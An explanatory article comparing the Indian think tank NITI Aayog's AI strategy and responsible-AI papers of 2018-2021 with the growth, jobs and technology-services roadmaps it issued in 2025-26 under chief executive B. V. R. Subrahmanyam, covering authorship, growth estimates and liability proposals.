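# NITI Aayog's AI policy under B. V. R. Subrahmanyam, compared with its papers of 2018 and 2021

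## NITI Aayog, its chief executives and its AI papers

NITI Aayog (the National Institution for Transforming India) is the Indian government's policy think tank. The Union Cabinet set it up on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, and the Prime Minister chairs it. Between 2018 and 2022 it published a national strategy for artificial intelligence, under the slogan #AIforAll, and several papers on responsible AI, meaning AI that is safe, fair, transparent and accountable and that protects privacy. In September and October 2025, under chief executive B. V. R. Subrahmanyam, it published a new set of AI papers, the two main ones about economic growth and jobs.

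The usual account is that NITI Aayog moved from ethics to growth. How far Subrahmanyam was responsible for any such move depends on who wrote the papers and which part of the government was running AI policy by the time they came out.

### An adviser without powers

NITI Aayog's job, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), is to supply "directional and policy inputs", draw up long-term strategies, and give technical advice to the central government and the states. It does not make law, and unlike the Planning Commission, it does not distribute development money to the states. Ministries can choose whether to adopt its proposals.

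NITI Aayog's AI papers are worded as advice. Amitabh Kant, the chief executive in 2018, introduced its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (the 2018 strategy) as a discussion paper, despite the title. He wrote that it deliberately left out how to carry out its recommendations and what they would cost, because those points needed wider consultation. In NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) (the growth roadmap), many of the proposals follow the phrase "India could consider", and the industry chapters list theirs under "potential enablers for consideration". Viksit Bharat, or "Developed India", is the government's goal of making India a developed country by 2047. NITI Aayog was more insistent in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) (the jobs roadmap), where it called for a new national body to train workers, the India AI Talent Mission, which only the government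 can create.

The chief executive runs NITI Aayog from day to day and presents its work to the public, but does not head it. At the end of 2025 the Prime Minister, a vice chairman (the economist Suman Bery) and five full-time members ranked above or alongside Subrahmanyam, and four senior ministers were ex officio members. The chief executive also has little job security. The government extended Subrahmanyam's contract for one year "or until further orders, whichever is earlier" (NITI Aayog, 2025). Someone on those terms is unlikely to pursue an AI policy that the government dislikes.

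### The sequence of papers

NITI Aayog's AI work began when the finance minister, in the budget speech for 2018–19, told it to establish a national programme on AI to guide research and development in new technologies. NITI Aayog started pilot projects in farming and health, consulted experts and technology companies, and published the 2018 strategy about four months after the speech.

Kant was chief executive from 2016 to mid-2022, so the responsible AI papers of 2020 and 2021 also came out under him. Parameswaran Iyer then held the post for less than eight months before leaving for the World Bank. The last of the ethics papers, on facial recognition, came out under Iyer. A Cabinet committee appointed Subrahmanyam for two years in Iyer's place, according to Outlook Business' *Who Is B V R Subrahmanyam, The New Niti Aayog CEO*. He started on 25 February 2023 and, with the one-year extension,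 served until 24 February 2026.

The 2025 papers covered social development as well as growth and jobs. NITI Aayog's *Division Reports*, a catalogue of its publications, lists three AI roadmaps for September and October of that year, including one on "inclusive societal development". A fourth, on India's technology services industry, followed in Subrahmanyam's last month.

| Date | Paper | Chief executive |
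|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence | Amitabh Kant |
| July 2020 | Draft on principles for responsible AI | Amitabh Kant |
| November 2020 | Draft on enforcing those principles | Amitabh Kant |
| February 2021 | Responsible AI, Part 1: principles | Amitabh Kant |
| August 2021 | Responsible AI, Part 2: putting the principles into practice | Amitabh Kant |
| November 2022 | Discussion paper on facial recognition | Parameswaran Iyer |
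| September 2025 | AI for Viksit Bharat (the growth roadmap) | B. V. R. Subrahmanyam |
| October 2025 | Roadmap on AI for Inclusive Societal Development | B. V. R. Subrahmanyam |
| October 2025 | Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy (the jobs roadmap) | B. V. R. Subrahmanyam |
| February 2026 | Roadmap for technology services | B. V. R. Subrahmanyam |

The table has a gap of nearly three years in the middle, which complicates any before-and-after comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month as the facial recognition paper, so the earlier papers date from a time when AI mostly meant systems for narrow tasks such as reading scans or matching faces. By 2025 chatbots were answering customers and writing code, work that millions of Indians do for a living, so NITI Aayog would have had reason to write more about jobs under any chief executive.

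Subrahmanyam's and Kant's careers are too alike to account for the difference between their papers, though Subrahmanyam's is sometimes given as part of the explanation. He is a retired officer of the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service. In 2021 and 2022 he was commerce secretary, the top official in the department that handles foreign trade, and in those years India signed trade agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Australia. An official with that background might well think of AI in terms of productivity and exports. But Kant came to NITI Aayog from the government's industrial policy department, where he had promoted the "Make in India" manufacturing campaign, and most of the ethics papers appeared under him.

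### Who wrote the papers

Kant signed the introduction to the 2018 strategy. In the acknowledgements, the NITI Aayog adviser Anna Roy credited four staff members for their part in the writing: Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru. She also thanked outside contributors, including the consultancy McKinsey, the technology companies IBM, Intel and Nvidia, and NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade association. She separately mentioned another consultancy, Accenture, for its "special contribution" to producing the report. Accenture is also the source of two of the opening diagrams.

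NITI Aayog worked with a different kind of organisation on the 2021 papers. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in Delhi, notes that the partner was the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works on rules for new technologies.

The 2025 roadmaps came from a new unit, the NITI Frontier Tech Hub. According to NITI Aayog's *NITI Frontier Tech Hub* page, the unit's purpose is to anticipate "mega technology shifts" and prepare India to use them for inclusive growth, supply chains and national security. The page lists thirteen staff, several of them junior, and gives "partnership led" as one of the unit's operating principles. The unit's chief architect is Debjani Ghosh, a former president of NASSCOM.

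With so few people, the Hub relied heavily on its partners. McKinsey supplied "analysis & insights" for the growth roadmap, according to the acknowledgements, and two McKinsey partners sat on its ten-member expert council, along with the chairman of Tata Sons and the head of Mahindra & Mahindra. The roadmap's opening estimate of what AI could add to the world economy comes from a 2023 McKinsey report. The front pages list no staff writers.

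NITI Aayog released the jobs roadmap on 10 October 2025 with NASSCOM and the Boston Consulting Group as partners, according to Outlook Money's *India at AI crossroads*. Five of the seven people on the roadmap's expert council were executives of IBM, Teleperformance, Infosys, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree. These companies know the work better than any official does. They also employ many of the people whose jobs the report is about, and they have an interest in what the government does for the industry.

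McKinsey and NASSCOM contributed in both 2018 and 2025, so their involvement alone cannot explain a change of emphasis. But in 2018 NITI Aayog's staff were the named contributors to the writing and consultants assisted them, whereas in 2025 a consultancy provided much of the analysis and the chief executive wrote a foreword.

A foreword by Subrahmanyam is good evidence that he endorsed an argument but not that he devised it, so his signed articles are a better guide to his own views. NITI Aayog lists several newspaper and magazine pieces by people connected with the Hub, including "Preparing India for an AI economy", which Subrahmanyam and Ghosh wrote in October 2025. They published another article, on lessons from China's technology policy, in March 2026, a month after Subrahmanyam left. He was also interested in AI's use outside the corporate economy. In IANS's *NITI Aayog unveils roadmap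 on AI to empower 490 million informal workers*, he called for research to make new technologies cheaper and for large-scale retraining, so that AI would reach people such as street vendors and casual labourers.

The wider government also backed the growth roadmap. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, launched it with Subrahmanyam on 15 September 2025, according to Governance Now's *NITI Aayog deploys AI to navigate the way to Viksit Bharat* (2025).

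### How the IT ministry took the lead

Vaishnaw's presence at the launch mattered because, by then, AI policy belonged to his ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). In 2018, the year NITI Aayog received its budget mandate, MeitY set up four AI committees of its own, on data, skills, national AI projects and legal and ethical questions. For two years it was unclear which body was in charge, and ORF considers that confusion one of the main reasons for the delay to the national AI programme. A committee under K. VijayRaghavan, the Prime Minister's principal scientific adviser, settled the question in September 2020 by naming MeitY the "nodal agency", the Indian term for the lead body.

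Both 2021 papers came out after that decision, so NITI Aayog was writing principles for a policy that another part of government would carry out. ORF therefore addressed its comments on the papers to MeitY and urged the ministry to fill the gaps NITI Aayog had left.

MeitY's programme finally received Cabinet approval on 7 March 2024, as the IndiaAI Mission. Its budget is about ₹10,372 crore over five years (roughly $1.25 billion at the time), and it has seven parts, which the government calls pillars:

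- **Computing power:** access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, for start-ups and researchers.
- **An innovation centre:** development of Indian AI models, including large language models.
- **Datasets:** a public platform, AIKosh, which held more than 350 datasets by July 2025.
- **Applications:** AI tools for areas such as farming, health and education.
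- **Skills:** university courses, and data laboratories in smaller cities.
- **Start-up finance:** funding for young AI companies.
- **Safe and trusted AI:** tools and guidelines for responsible AI.

The Cabinet originally aimed for more than 10,000 GPUs. Eighteen months later, in the growth roadmap, NITI Aayog put the planned number at over 38,000.

Some of this resembles the 2018 strategy, in which NITI Aayog proposed shared computing infrastructure and a national marketplace for data. MeitY may not have taken the ideas from there, since other countries were making similar plans. But by 2025 the ministry had money and staff for things that NITI Aayog had only been able to recommend, including responsible AI. NITI Aayog therefore had less reason to write another set of principles and more reason to work on industries and employment.

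The jobs roadmap fits this division of labour. NITI Aayog proposed that its AI Talent Mission coordinate with the IndiaAI Mission on computing power and open data, and did not suggest taking over either. The IT ministry now also speaks for the government on the larger questions about AI. In September 2026 the ministry saw no reason for India to slow down, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), while officials said the government was concerned about AI safety and that a duty to report incidents already existed.

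### After Subrahmanyam

Subrahmanyam's last AI paper appeared in mid-February 2026, less than two weeks before his term ended. According to Business Standard's *Niti Aayog* page, NITI Aayog used the paper to warn that the labour-heavy model of Indian IT services would not sustain future growth, and to tell companies to sell results and their own technology. The paper seems to be the separate publication on technology services promised in the growth roadmap. After the launch, Lokmat Times (2026) quoted Ghosh calling AI "a structural rewrite" of the industry.

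The government then took nearly six months to install a successor. In the meantime, Nidhi Chhibber, who headed NITI Aayog's monitoring and evaluation office, held the post as an additional duty, according to Business Standard's *Who is Anurag Jain, the new NITI Aayog CEO succeeding BVR Subrahmanyam?* (2026). Anurag Jain took charge on 17 August 2026 for a two-year term. He had earlier been secretary of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, the successor to Kant's old department, according to his official NITI Aayog biography.

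AI stayed on NITI Aayog's agenda between chief executives. In April 2026 Bery, the vice chairman, released a report on digital public infrastructure, the shared public systems behind India's digital identity numbers and instant payments. According to News On AIR's *NITI Aayog releases report DPI @2047* (2026), he said at the launch that attention had shifted from GDP to productivity, because better jobs depend on it, and that the report showed how AI and these systems would affect productivity.

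NITI Aayog's Governing Council, where the Prime Minister meets the chief ministers of the states, held its annual meeting two months later. Malik (2026), in *Modi calls on states to leverage AI, tackle cyber fraud*, reported that Narendra Modi asked the states to treat AI as an opportunity, teach people AI skills, and seek investment in AI and data centres. He also asked for safeguards against social problems such as cyber fraud and drug abuse, and proposed prevention, awareness campaigns and good governance as remedies. The report of the meeting mentions no new rules for AI systems themselves.

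NITI Aayog does not appear to have published another general paper on AI since February 2026. Its *Division Reports* has no AI title for July to November, and NITI Aayog listed none for March or April. However, the catalogue is incomplete, as its July to November entries also omit a report on data centres that NITI Aayog released on 14 October. The Frontier Tech Hub developed that report, according to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability* (2026), so the unit that produced the 2025 roadmaps continued its work after the chief executive who wrote their forewords had left.

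The October report is a guide for states that want to attract data centres. The AI economy needs these centres, but they use a great deal of electricity, water and land. NITI Aayog advised states to treat them as strategic infrastructure and to plan for their whole life, including their closure. At the launch, Jain said that nine or ten states had already shown interest (Rediff, *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure*, 2026).

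## The purpose of AI policy: social benefit and economic growth

In its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog gave AI policy three aims: economic growth, social development, and an "AI Garage", in which India would develop AI tools for other developing countries. It called AI a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, and expected it to automate complex tasks, make workers and equipment more productive, and carry innovations from one industry to another. It also cited an Accenture forecast that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. The news site OpenGov Asia puts that gain at $957 billion of extra GDP.

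Growth was an aim from the start, but social benefit had priority. Kant wrote in the introduction that India should be guided by "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth". He gave the example of farming, where the government would have to lead because private companies acting alone might find it unprofitable to introduce AI, or might do it inefficiently. His rule was about where the government should put its effort, and he did not suggest that India should accept slower growth.

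The Garage idea was both charitable and commercial. NITI Aayog's example was an AI tool for detecting tuberculosis early, which other countries in Asia and Africa could adopt once India had refined it. Indian IT companies would also sell AI as a service around the world.

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, objected early to the Garage aim. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) criticised NITI Aayog in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* for calling India an "ideal test-bed". India had no comprehensive privacy law at the time, and they argued that it should not seek leadership by using its own people to test technologies with unknown effects. Anna Roy, who led the work on the strategy, told FactorDaily in 2018 that countries in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America could use Indian tools because they had similar problems. That explains why the tools might work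 abroad, but it does not answer the objection about who bears the risk during testing.

By 2025, the 2018 aim of making India an AI "Garage" for developing countries was less prominent. In its growth roadmap, NITI Aayog wrote about foreign countries mainly as markets for Indian drugs, car parts and software, and the approval rules that concerned it were American, European and Japanese.

### How NITI Aayog chose its sectors

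The two papers differ most clearly in their choice of industries. In 2018 NITI Aayog reviewed uses of AI across the economy and picked five areas: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. It chose them because it thought private companies would not achieve the results society needed there.

The reasoning relies on externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who are not party to it. A cheap test that catches tuberculosis early also protects the patient's neighbours, who pay nothing for it. The company selling the test earns less than the test is worth to society, so it invests too little. NITI Aayog saw the same problem in farming. It cited a McKinsey analysis that put the potential value of AI in agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors, although more than half of India's population works in farming, according to FactorDaily.

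By contrast, NITI Aayog left banking and manufacturing to private firms. Banks were already using AI for customer service, credit scores and fraud detection. For manufacturing, it cited a Boston Consulting Group study that ranked India third in the world for AI use, with 19% of companies using it to a significant extent.

NITI Aayog left out manufacturing and services on purpose, though Abraham and colleagues called their absence "an oversight". The critics wanted manufacturing included partly because of AI's effects on safety and jobs, and services because of privacy. These concerns still matter because the government cannot decide where to watch for harm by using a rule for where to promote AI. The harm may well be greatest in the industries that adopt AI fastest.

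In the growth roadmap, NITI Aayog selected industries by their economic weight. It therefore gave priority to banking and manufacturing, which it had left off its 2018 list because of their commercial strength. It wrote detailed chapters on banking, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and the automotive industry, and estimated that the last three and financial services would together make up roughly 25% of India's GDP in 2035. It suggested extending the analysis to construction, wholesale and retail trade, and professional services, which would make up another 25%.

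Ruchi Gupta, executive director of the Future of India Foundation, criticised this change soon after the launch. In AI Spectrum India's *NITI Aayog's new AI report projects $600 billion GDP boost by 2035*, she said that the earlier strategy had "a stronger public-interest framing" and that the new one was lopsided because industry dominated its expert council. Her criticism is fair if the growth roadmap is read alone. But at the launch, Subrahmanyam had presented it as a roadmap for industry and promised another on the government's use of AI. NITI Aayog published its roadmap on social development the following month, so the aims of its 2018 paper were divided between separate papers.

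Some of the 2018 reasoning also appears in the growth roadmap. Small manufacturers cannot afford the computers and testing equipment that large ones buy, so NITI Aayog suggested that the government consider funding shared facilities for them. For car parts, it proposed three digital testing laboratories, with subsidised access for small firms and start-ups and open access for academics. The argument is still for public action where the market falls short, but it now applies to small firms within profitable industries.

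### How the growth estimates add up

The growth roadmap starts from a target of 8% growth a year, the rate that NITI Aayog considers necessary for Viksit Bharat. India's GDP was about $3.6 trillion in 2024. At 8% a year, it would reach $8.3 trillion in 2035. At 5.7%, which NITI Aayog treats as the current growth rate, it would reach $6.6 trillion. NITI Aayog expects three uses of AI to close most of the $1.7 trillion gap.

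| Use of AI | Share of the gap | That share of $1.7 trillion | NITI Aayog's own dollar estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption across industries | 30–35% | $510–595 billion | $500–600 billion |
| Research and development | at least 20–30% | $340–510 billion | $280–475 billion |
| Technology services | 15–20% | $255–340 billion | left to a separate paper |
| Total | 65–85% | about $1.1–1.45 trillion | |

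On these figures, AI closes most of the gap, and the remaining 15–35% has to come from elsewhere. The research figures also do not quite match, since an extra $280–475 billion is 16–28% of the gap, slightly less than the "minimum" of 20–30% that NITI Aayog gives.

At the launch, Subrahmanyam said AI would add "at least 2 trillion dollars extra by 2035", according to The Tribune's *AI to create new job opportunities, add USD 2 trillion extra*. That is more than the gap between the two growth paths, and well above the $1.1–1.45 trillion that the roadmap supports. He may have had another figure from the roadmap in mind. NITI Aayog wrote that India could capture 10–15% of the $17–26 trillion that AI might add to the world economy, which works out at $1.7–3.9 trillion. But NITI Aayog did not use that estimate to calculate the gain to India's GDP.

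News outlets also disagreed about the total AI could add. Entrepreneur India attributed the entire gap to AI in its headline, *AI Could Add up to USD 1.7 Trillion to India's Economy*, while Gupta (2025), in *AI Adoption Can Bridge $1.4 Tn Growth Gap*, gave $1.1–1.4 trillion, which is consistent with the roadmap's shares.

All of these totals depend on the 5.7% baseline. *Gauging AI impact on growth, job losses* (Padaki and Roychoudhury, 2025) repeats that number with the qualification "as per the report". If India would grow at 6.5% a year without extra help from AI, its GDP would reach about $7.2 trillion in 2035, and the gap AI would have to fill to reach the target would shrink from $1.7 trillion to about $1.1 trillion. The same dollar gain from AI would then close a much larger share of the gap.

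The industry chapters cover only part of the expected gain. NITI Aayog estimates that AI could add $50–55 billion in financial services and $85–100 billion in manufacturing, together about a quarter of the $500–600 billion expected from adoption. The rest would come from other sectors in the model, which have no chapters of their own.

The research estimate is harder to check. NITI Aayog began with 18 fast-growing fields, 11 of them from a McKinsey list, and projected that their combined revenue would rise from $640–750 billion in 2023 to $3.6–4.5 trillion in 2035. It converted the increase into GDP and chose ten fields where it considered AI the main source of growth, including semiconductors, cloud services, medical devices and biopharmaceuticals. These ten would add $380–660 billion to GDP. NITI Aayog attributed $280–475 billion of that, a little under three-quarters, to AI itself, but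 did not explain the proportion in its written account of the method.

The gains in the detailed examples are much smaller. New drugs would bring in $5–8 billion, and vehicle software and AI-designed car parts would together be worth $5.5–8 billion in 2035. Most of the research gain would therefore have to come from fields that NITI Aayog lists but does not examine in detail.

Outside experts also questioned whether India could capture these gains. In Gupta's report, the cyber-security specialist Amit Dubey said India would need secure computing, strong networks and trained workers. Anuj Agarwal, who chairs a research centre on cyber crime, warned in the same report against depending on imported technology. NITI Aayog had made some of the same points in its lists of risks, which include shortages of chips and engineers. But it linked those risks to particular industries and did not lower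 the headline estimate to account for them.

The 2018 and 2025 forecasts use different methods but are similar in size. Closing 65–85% of the gap would raise growth by roughly 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year, compared with 1.3 in Accenture's forecast. NITI Aayog already expected AI to make India considerably richer when Kant wrote his rule about social goods. It later changed how much weight it gave that expectation when choosing which industries to study.

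### What the productivity model assumes about workers

The estimate of $500–600 billion from AI adoption also contains an assumption about jobs. NITI Aayog calculated it in five steps:

1. Divide each sector's output in 2022 by its number of workers, to get output per worker.
2. Estimate how much of the sector's work AI could take over by 2035. For this NITI Aayog used a McKinsey model covering about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities. "AI" here includes robots as well as software.
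3. Assume that the displaced workers find other work in the same sector, and count them as an addition to the workforce.
4. Multiply the enlarged workforce by output per worker, and turn the result into a yearly growth rate.
5. Add the extra growth to the growth expected anyway, and apply the total to GDP in 2024.

The third step matters most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sector has 100 workers who each produce one unit. AI then takes over 20% of the work and produces the 20 units that 20 workers used to make.

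| What happens to the 20 workers | Output of AI and the other 80 workers | Output of the 20 workers | Total output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All find work in the sector and are as productive as before | 100 | 20 | 120 | 20% |
| All find work in the sector but are a fifth less productive | 100 | 16 | 116 | 16% |
| None finds work | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

In this model, machines only replace output that people were already producing, so all the growth comes from the displaced workers' new jobs. The gain equals the share of work automated, multiplied by the share of displaced workers who find new jobs, multiplied by their productivity there relative to their old jobs. If half of the 20 workers found equally productive jobs, the gain would be 10%.

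NITI Aayog allowed for displaced workers being up to 20% less productive, as in the second row of the table, but assumed that none of them would stay out of work. Because the forecast of $500–600 billion rests on that assumption, it is not evidence that AI will leave employment intact.

The model may also miss some gains. If AI makes banking cheaper, customers can spend the savings elsewhere and create jobs in other sectors. NITI Aayog seems to have taken this wider view at the end of the roadmap, where it wrote that displaced workers might need to move into other growing sectors. A bank that can process 20% more loans still needs people who want to borrow, and NITI Aayog added that productivity gains would have to be matched by new markets.

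Ruchi Gupta doubted that India could manage such a transition easily. She told AI Spectrum India that NITI Aayog had cited Singapore's industry plans without working out how they would apply in India, which has surplus labour and far fewer formal jobs.

### What became of the 2018 proposals

In 2018, NITI Aayog proposed shared computing, a data marketplace and a network of research centres. These would have served the social aim, because start-ups and universities working on health or farming could not afford them alone.

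Shared computing has progressed furthest. NITI Aayog proposed a cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT, with a capacity of 100 AI petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), to support work in areas such as farming and health. It credited the description to Nvidia, which sells the chips such a system needs. It later published a separate approach paper on the platform, *AIRAWAT* (2020).

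NITI Aayog asked for ₹7,500 crore (75 billion rupees, then roughly $1 billion) to fund AIRAWAT as well as five basic and twenty applied research centres, according to Electronics B2B. In 2019 a finance ministry committee approved ₹7,000 crore, to be spent by 2024–25. Electronics For You's *Finance Ministry Finally Clears NITI Aayog's Rs 7,000 Cr AI Plan* attributed the earlier delay to the dispute with MeitY. The full national programme did not come until the IndiaAI Mission.

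In the meantime the government built a smaller version. Digital India, the government's digital programme, describes a trial AIRAWAT system of 200 petaflops, twice the capacity that NITI Aayog first suggested. A state computing centre in Pune runs it, and in 2023 it ranked 75th among the world's supercomputers, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026). The centre, a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, had support from Amazon Web Services for the study. NITI Aayog's growth roadmap lists AIRAWAT as part of the IndiaAI Mission.

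The mission has since gone far beyond the 2018 plan. The Centre for Society and Policy counted more than 34,000 GPUs by May 2025, of which 22,754 had been allotted by November. The users included 62 researchers and academic institutions, 42 government bodies, and 33 start-ups and small firms. An hour on a high-end chip costs about ₹150 before subsidy, less than half the usual price from an international cloud provider. A committee can cut the bill by up to 40%, partly based on a project's contribution to the social good, so MeitY still applies a version of Kant's rule when it allots computing power.

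The capacity is still modest by international standards. The Centre for Society and Policy noted that training one of the most advanced models can take 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs at once, and India's are spread across many institutions. ThePrint reported that a parliamentary committee examining MeitY's budget for 2026–27 found funding gaps and slow spending in the IndiaAI Mission.

Padaki and Roychoudhury argued that two of the 2025 reports neglected AI as digital public infrastructure. Their criticism is too strong for the growth roadmap, in which NITI Aayog proposed a fund to support shared data and computing "as public goods" in finance, and suggested linking AI to India's existing payment systems. But these ideas appear in lists of options for particular industries, whereas shared infrastructure was one of the main proposals in 2018.

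Only part of the 2018 plan for a data marketplace has survived. NITI Aayog worried that a few large companies held most of the useful data and that new firms could not buy any at a fair price. Its National AI Marketplace would have had three sections, for trading data, hiring people to label it, and selling finished AI models. NITI Aayog favoured a decentralised system based on blockchain, a shared digital record of transactions, so that owners could trace their data and be paid for it. A clinic could then have sold its scans, with its patients' permission, to a company developing a diagnostic tool.

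The government built public data libraries instead. NITI Aayog opened the National Data and Analytics Platform in 2022, and by November 2025 it held 6,088 datasets from 53 ministries, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. MeitY's AIKosh had 3,528 datasets by then, ten times the figure the growth roadmap had given two months earlier. The roadmap's figure was already out of date when it was published, because Vaishnaw had told Parliament in July that AIKosh held more than 1,000 datasets and 208 models, according to AI Spectrum India.

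These libraries make government data easier to find, but they do not give a private clinic or factory a reason to share its own. In 2025 NITI Aayog therefore returned to the marketplace idea, which had not been carried out in seven years. It suggested a market for certified non-personal data with privacy labels, and a "Manufacturing Data Grid" where companies could trade production data. The main example was now factories instead of clinics.

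In 2018 NITI Aayog proposed a network of two kinds of research centre. Centres of Research Excellence would do basic research, at ₹50–100 crore each, and International Centres for Transformational AI would work with private partners to develop applications in the five priority areas, at ₹200–500 crore each. The network does not appear to exist under those names. The nearest equivalent is the government's Centres of Excellence for AI, which its press office, PIB, described in October 2025 as central to the government's AI work, along with the IndiaAI Mission.

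In the growth roadmap, NITI Aayog again asked for university research posts and centres of excellence, but mostly in fields such as chip design, robotics, battery chemistry and vehicle software. It did not repeat its most ambitious research proposal of 2018, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. India would have coordinated the launch of this international institute, which would have worked on problems such as explainable AI and shared its results with the world.

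## Ethics and responsible AI before and after 2023

In its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog gave about five pages to ethics, privacy and security. It pointed out that human decision-makers are biased too, and that software able to weigh more information might treat people more fairly. It still wanted "much higher standards for privacy and protection" when AI made the decisions.

NITI Aayog rejected the view, common among developers, that algorithms are neutral. A system that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudice in them. There was no general solution, so it proposed identifying the bias in each system, measuring its effects and reducing it. It asked for explanations that users could follow rather than publication of the code. It worried that too much disclosure would help people game a system, as loan applicants might if they knew which answers raised their score. It also supported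 the data protection law then being drafted, privacy rules for particular industries and a public awareness campaign in several languages.

### A liability scheme that favoured developers

NITI Aayog also suggested how the courts might handle harm caused by AI. The scheme had four parts:

- **A negligence test.** Victims would have to show that someone had been careless. Under strict liability, the alternative, it is enough to show that the product caused the harm.
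- **Safe harbours.** Developers that had taken proper steps to design, test, monitor and improve a product would have limited liability or none.
- **Proportionate liability.** Each company would pay only its own share of the damages.
- **Actual harm.** Nobody could sue over harm that was merely feared or speculative.

Suppose a diagnostic tool misses a cancer, and a court sets the damages at ₹10 lakh (one million rupees) and finds the developer 30% at fault and the hospital 70%. The hospital then goes bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, which NITI Aayog rejected, the patient could recover the full ₹10 lakh from the developer. Under proportionate liability, the patient would get ₹3 lakh from the developer, and a safe harbour might reduce that to nothing. The scheme makes AI less risky to develop but leaves people harmed by AI to bear more of the loss.

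NITI Aayog reasoned that the debate should move from assigning blame to finding the part that failed. It cited airlines, which became safe because experts investigated every accident in detail. But none of its four measures would have created an investigator for AI failures.

The 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence also proposed an ethics council at each of its planned research centres, and a consortium of these councils to set standard practices. Like the centres, the councils were presumably never set up.

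### Seven risks and seven principles

*Principles for Responsible AI*, Part 1 of NITI Aayog's 2021 papers, focuses much more on the people AI affects. It covers seven "systems considerations", NITI Aayog's term for risks that come from the way a particular system works.

| Risk | Example in Part 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody understands the system well enough to rely on it in new conditions | An image classifier told wolves from huskies by the background of the picture |
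| People cannot find out why it made a decision | Doctors assumed that IBM's Watson for Oncology was wrong whenever it disagreed with them |
| It is biased against some groups | Amazon's experimental hiring tool learned from ten years of résumés to rate men above women |
| Its mistakes cut people off from services | Fraud detection in public health insurance |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for harm | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 |
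| It invades privacy | Clearview AI trained facial recognition on more than 3 billion images from social media |
| Attackers can manipulate it | A tiny change to a photograph of a panda made a classifier 99.3% sure that it was a gibbon |

NITI Aayog also identified two risks to society as a whole: job losses and the use of psychological profiles to manipulate people, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In that case, a political consultancy obtained Facebook data on up to 87 million people, more than 560,000 of them in India.

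The health insurance case shows how NITI Aayog derived a principle from a risk. India's public scheme, PM-JAY, uses AI to flag suspected fraud, and high accuracy alone does not make this safe. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and the system classifies 99% of both honest and fraudulent claims correctly, it flags 990 fraudulent claims and 990 honest ones, so half of the claims it flags are honest.

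For this reason, the National Health Authority, which runs the scheme, does not let a fraud flag stop anyone's treatment. Staff at a state anti-fraud unit receive the reasons for the flag and investigate, and the hospital gets its money once they have settled their queries. The authority also reserved 8% of the marks in its tender for suppliers' ability to learn from feedback, reduce false alarms and handle errors. These rules protect patients better than they protect hospitals, which wait for payment even when the flag is wrong.

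NITI Aayog connected such cases to Article 21 of the Constitution, the right to life, because several High Courts have held that it includes health care and access to health insurance. Its principle of inclusivity and non-discrimination accordingly covers unfair exclusion from services as well as prejudice. The full list is:

1. **Safety and reliability:** AI should work as intended, with monitoring throughout its life and compensation for unexpected harm.
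2. **Equality:** AI must treat people equally when their relevant circumstances are the same.
3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination:** AI should not deny people opportunities because of their identity, deepen divisions such as caste and religion, or unfairly exclude anyone from services.
4. **Privacy and security:** AI should keep training data private and secure, with access only for authorised people.
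5. **Transparency:** outsiders should be able to examine a system's design and workings as far as possible.
6. **Accountability:** everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI must answer for their actions and should assess the risks.
7. **Protection and reinforcement of positive human values:** AI should promote such values and not disturb social harmony.

The call for compensation is hard to reconcile with the 2018 liability scheme, in which victims have to prove negligence. NITI Aayog itself now explained that negligence is difficult to prove because several companies may have contributed to a system whose reasoning nobody can see.

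NITI Aayog based the principles on "constitutional morality". The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Navtej Johar*, its 2018 judgment decriminalising gay sex, to protect a minority's rights against the moral views of the majority. The seventh principle can conflict with this idea, because a majority can always complain that a minority disturbs social harmony. NITI Aayog preferred constitutional to social morality, which suggests that the minority should prevail, but it did not discuss the conflict.

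Part 1 covers only "narrow AI", which NITI Aayog defines as systems designed for specific problems that would normally need an expert. It explicitly excludes artificial general intelligence, which would match humans at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. Chatbots do not fit the definition of narrow AI well, so the paper was already out of date in this respect when Subrahmanyam took office.

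Growth was also part of the argument in 2021. NITI Aayog repeated Accenture's forecast of what AI could add to the economy, and cited a Capgemini survey in which 41% of senior executives said they had abandoned an AI system over ethical concerns. Even before the growth roadmap, it expected the principles to protect the public and to encourage the use of AI by increasing trust.

### From principles to enforcement

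Part 2, *Operationalizing Principles for Responsible AI* (Satish and Syal 2021), proposed regulating AI according to risk. The government would impose the strictest requirements on systems that could violate fundamental rights or were very likely to cause harm. Companies would regulate themselves where the risk was low. Where the risk was unclear, they would test products in "sandboxes", controlled trials supervised by a regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for finance and health, would stay in charge of AI in their own industries.

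The government would also encourage more companies to adopt responsible practices by having ministries buy AI only from suppliers that followed them. Satish and Syal also asked the government to train officials, fund research on how AI affects marginalised communities, and release more public data so that developers could test their systems for bias.

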